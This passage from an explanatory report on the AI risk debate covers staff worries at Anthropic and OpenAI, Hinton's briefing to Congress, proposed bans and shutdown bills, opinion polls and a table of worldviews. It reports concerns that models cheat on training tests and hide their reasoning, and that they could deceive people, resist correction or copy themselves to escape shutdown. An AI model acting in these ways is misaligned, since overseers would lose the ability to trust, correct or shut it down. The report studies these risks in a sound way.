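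On 24 November Axios, which had spoken to more than two dozen people, reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Their worries included models learning to cheat on the tests that reward them during training and increasingly hiding their reasoning, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who expected that models cleverer than people would be able to "trick us successfully". These employees know the unreleased systems better than almost anyone, but outsiders can't check what they saw. Some of them thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

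Members of Congress had begun calling for restrictions before the proof. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, briefed them on 16 September. Asked how long they had to introduce safeguards, he gave a personal judgement of "maybe a year, but not much more than a year". SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that only one Republican, Senator John Kennedy, attended. Kennedy said even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity would be serious, but Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

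Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place, and create a government department for AI. Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari renewed the call for a ban after Wang's post. A more modest bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. This requirement might not stop an AI that had copied itself elsewhere, but it would help with less capable systems.

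A ban in one country would also leave others free to continue. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

Many Americans wanted more caution than their president did. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Forty-seven per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

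The Quinnipiac poll also found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI acting on its own. After Wang's post, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further than the first group and said that the danger was the people who control AI, not superintelligence. Both groups can support some of the same laws, such as those requiring independent safety tests. But they may disagree about giving a government sole control of advanced AI, because that could make accidents less likely and tyranny easier.

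### Disagreements that evidence could not settle

Some of these disputes concern facts, and experiments or experience could settle them. Others concern what people want a civilisation for:

| Expected future | Main factual question | Main question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Will capable machines resist correction? | Would human extinction be a disaster even if machines flourished? |
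| Gradual loss of influence | Will institutions serve people they no longer need? | Is a comfortable life enough without a say in events? |
| Succession | Will the heirs be conscious, and what will they care about? | Does it matter that the heirs aren't human? |
| Rapid progress under human direction | Can people supervise AI that improves this fast? | How much risk is an earlier cure worth? |
| Continuity | Will adoption stay slow enough for people to adapt? | How should people share the benefits and the power? |

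Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their guide that contradictory worldviews can each seem obvious to the people who hold them. Someone who expects superintelligence may see the Hugging Face incident as an early sign of something worse, while someone who sees AI as a normal technology may see a badly secured experiment. Further incidents could bring the two views closer, particularly if ordinary security measures worked or repeatedly failed.

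Even if people agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about whether to delay advanced AI. Suppose everyone agreed that a one-year delay would make human extinction less likely, but that 20 million people whom AI could have saved would die, a third of the roughly 60 million who die each year. If only the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive count, the delay must lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.24 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a hundred times as many future people also count, a reduction of 0.0024 points is enough.

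Someone who regards conscious machines as worthy heirs might demand a larger reduction, because she would not see the end of humanity as the end of everything valuable. Someone with an incurable illness might also demand one, because a cure might come too late. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But the risk of extinction would fall on everyone, including people who never agreed to take it.
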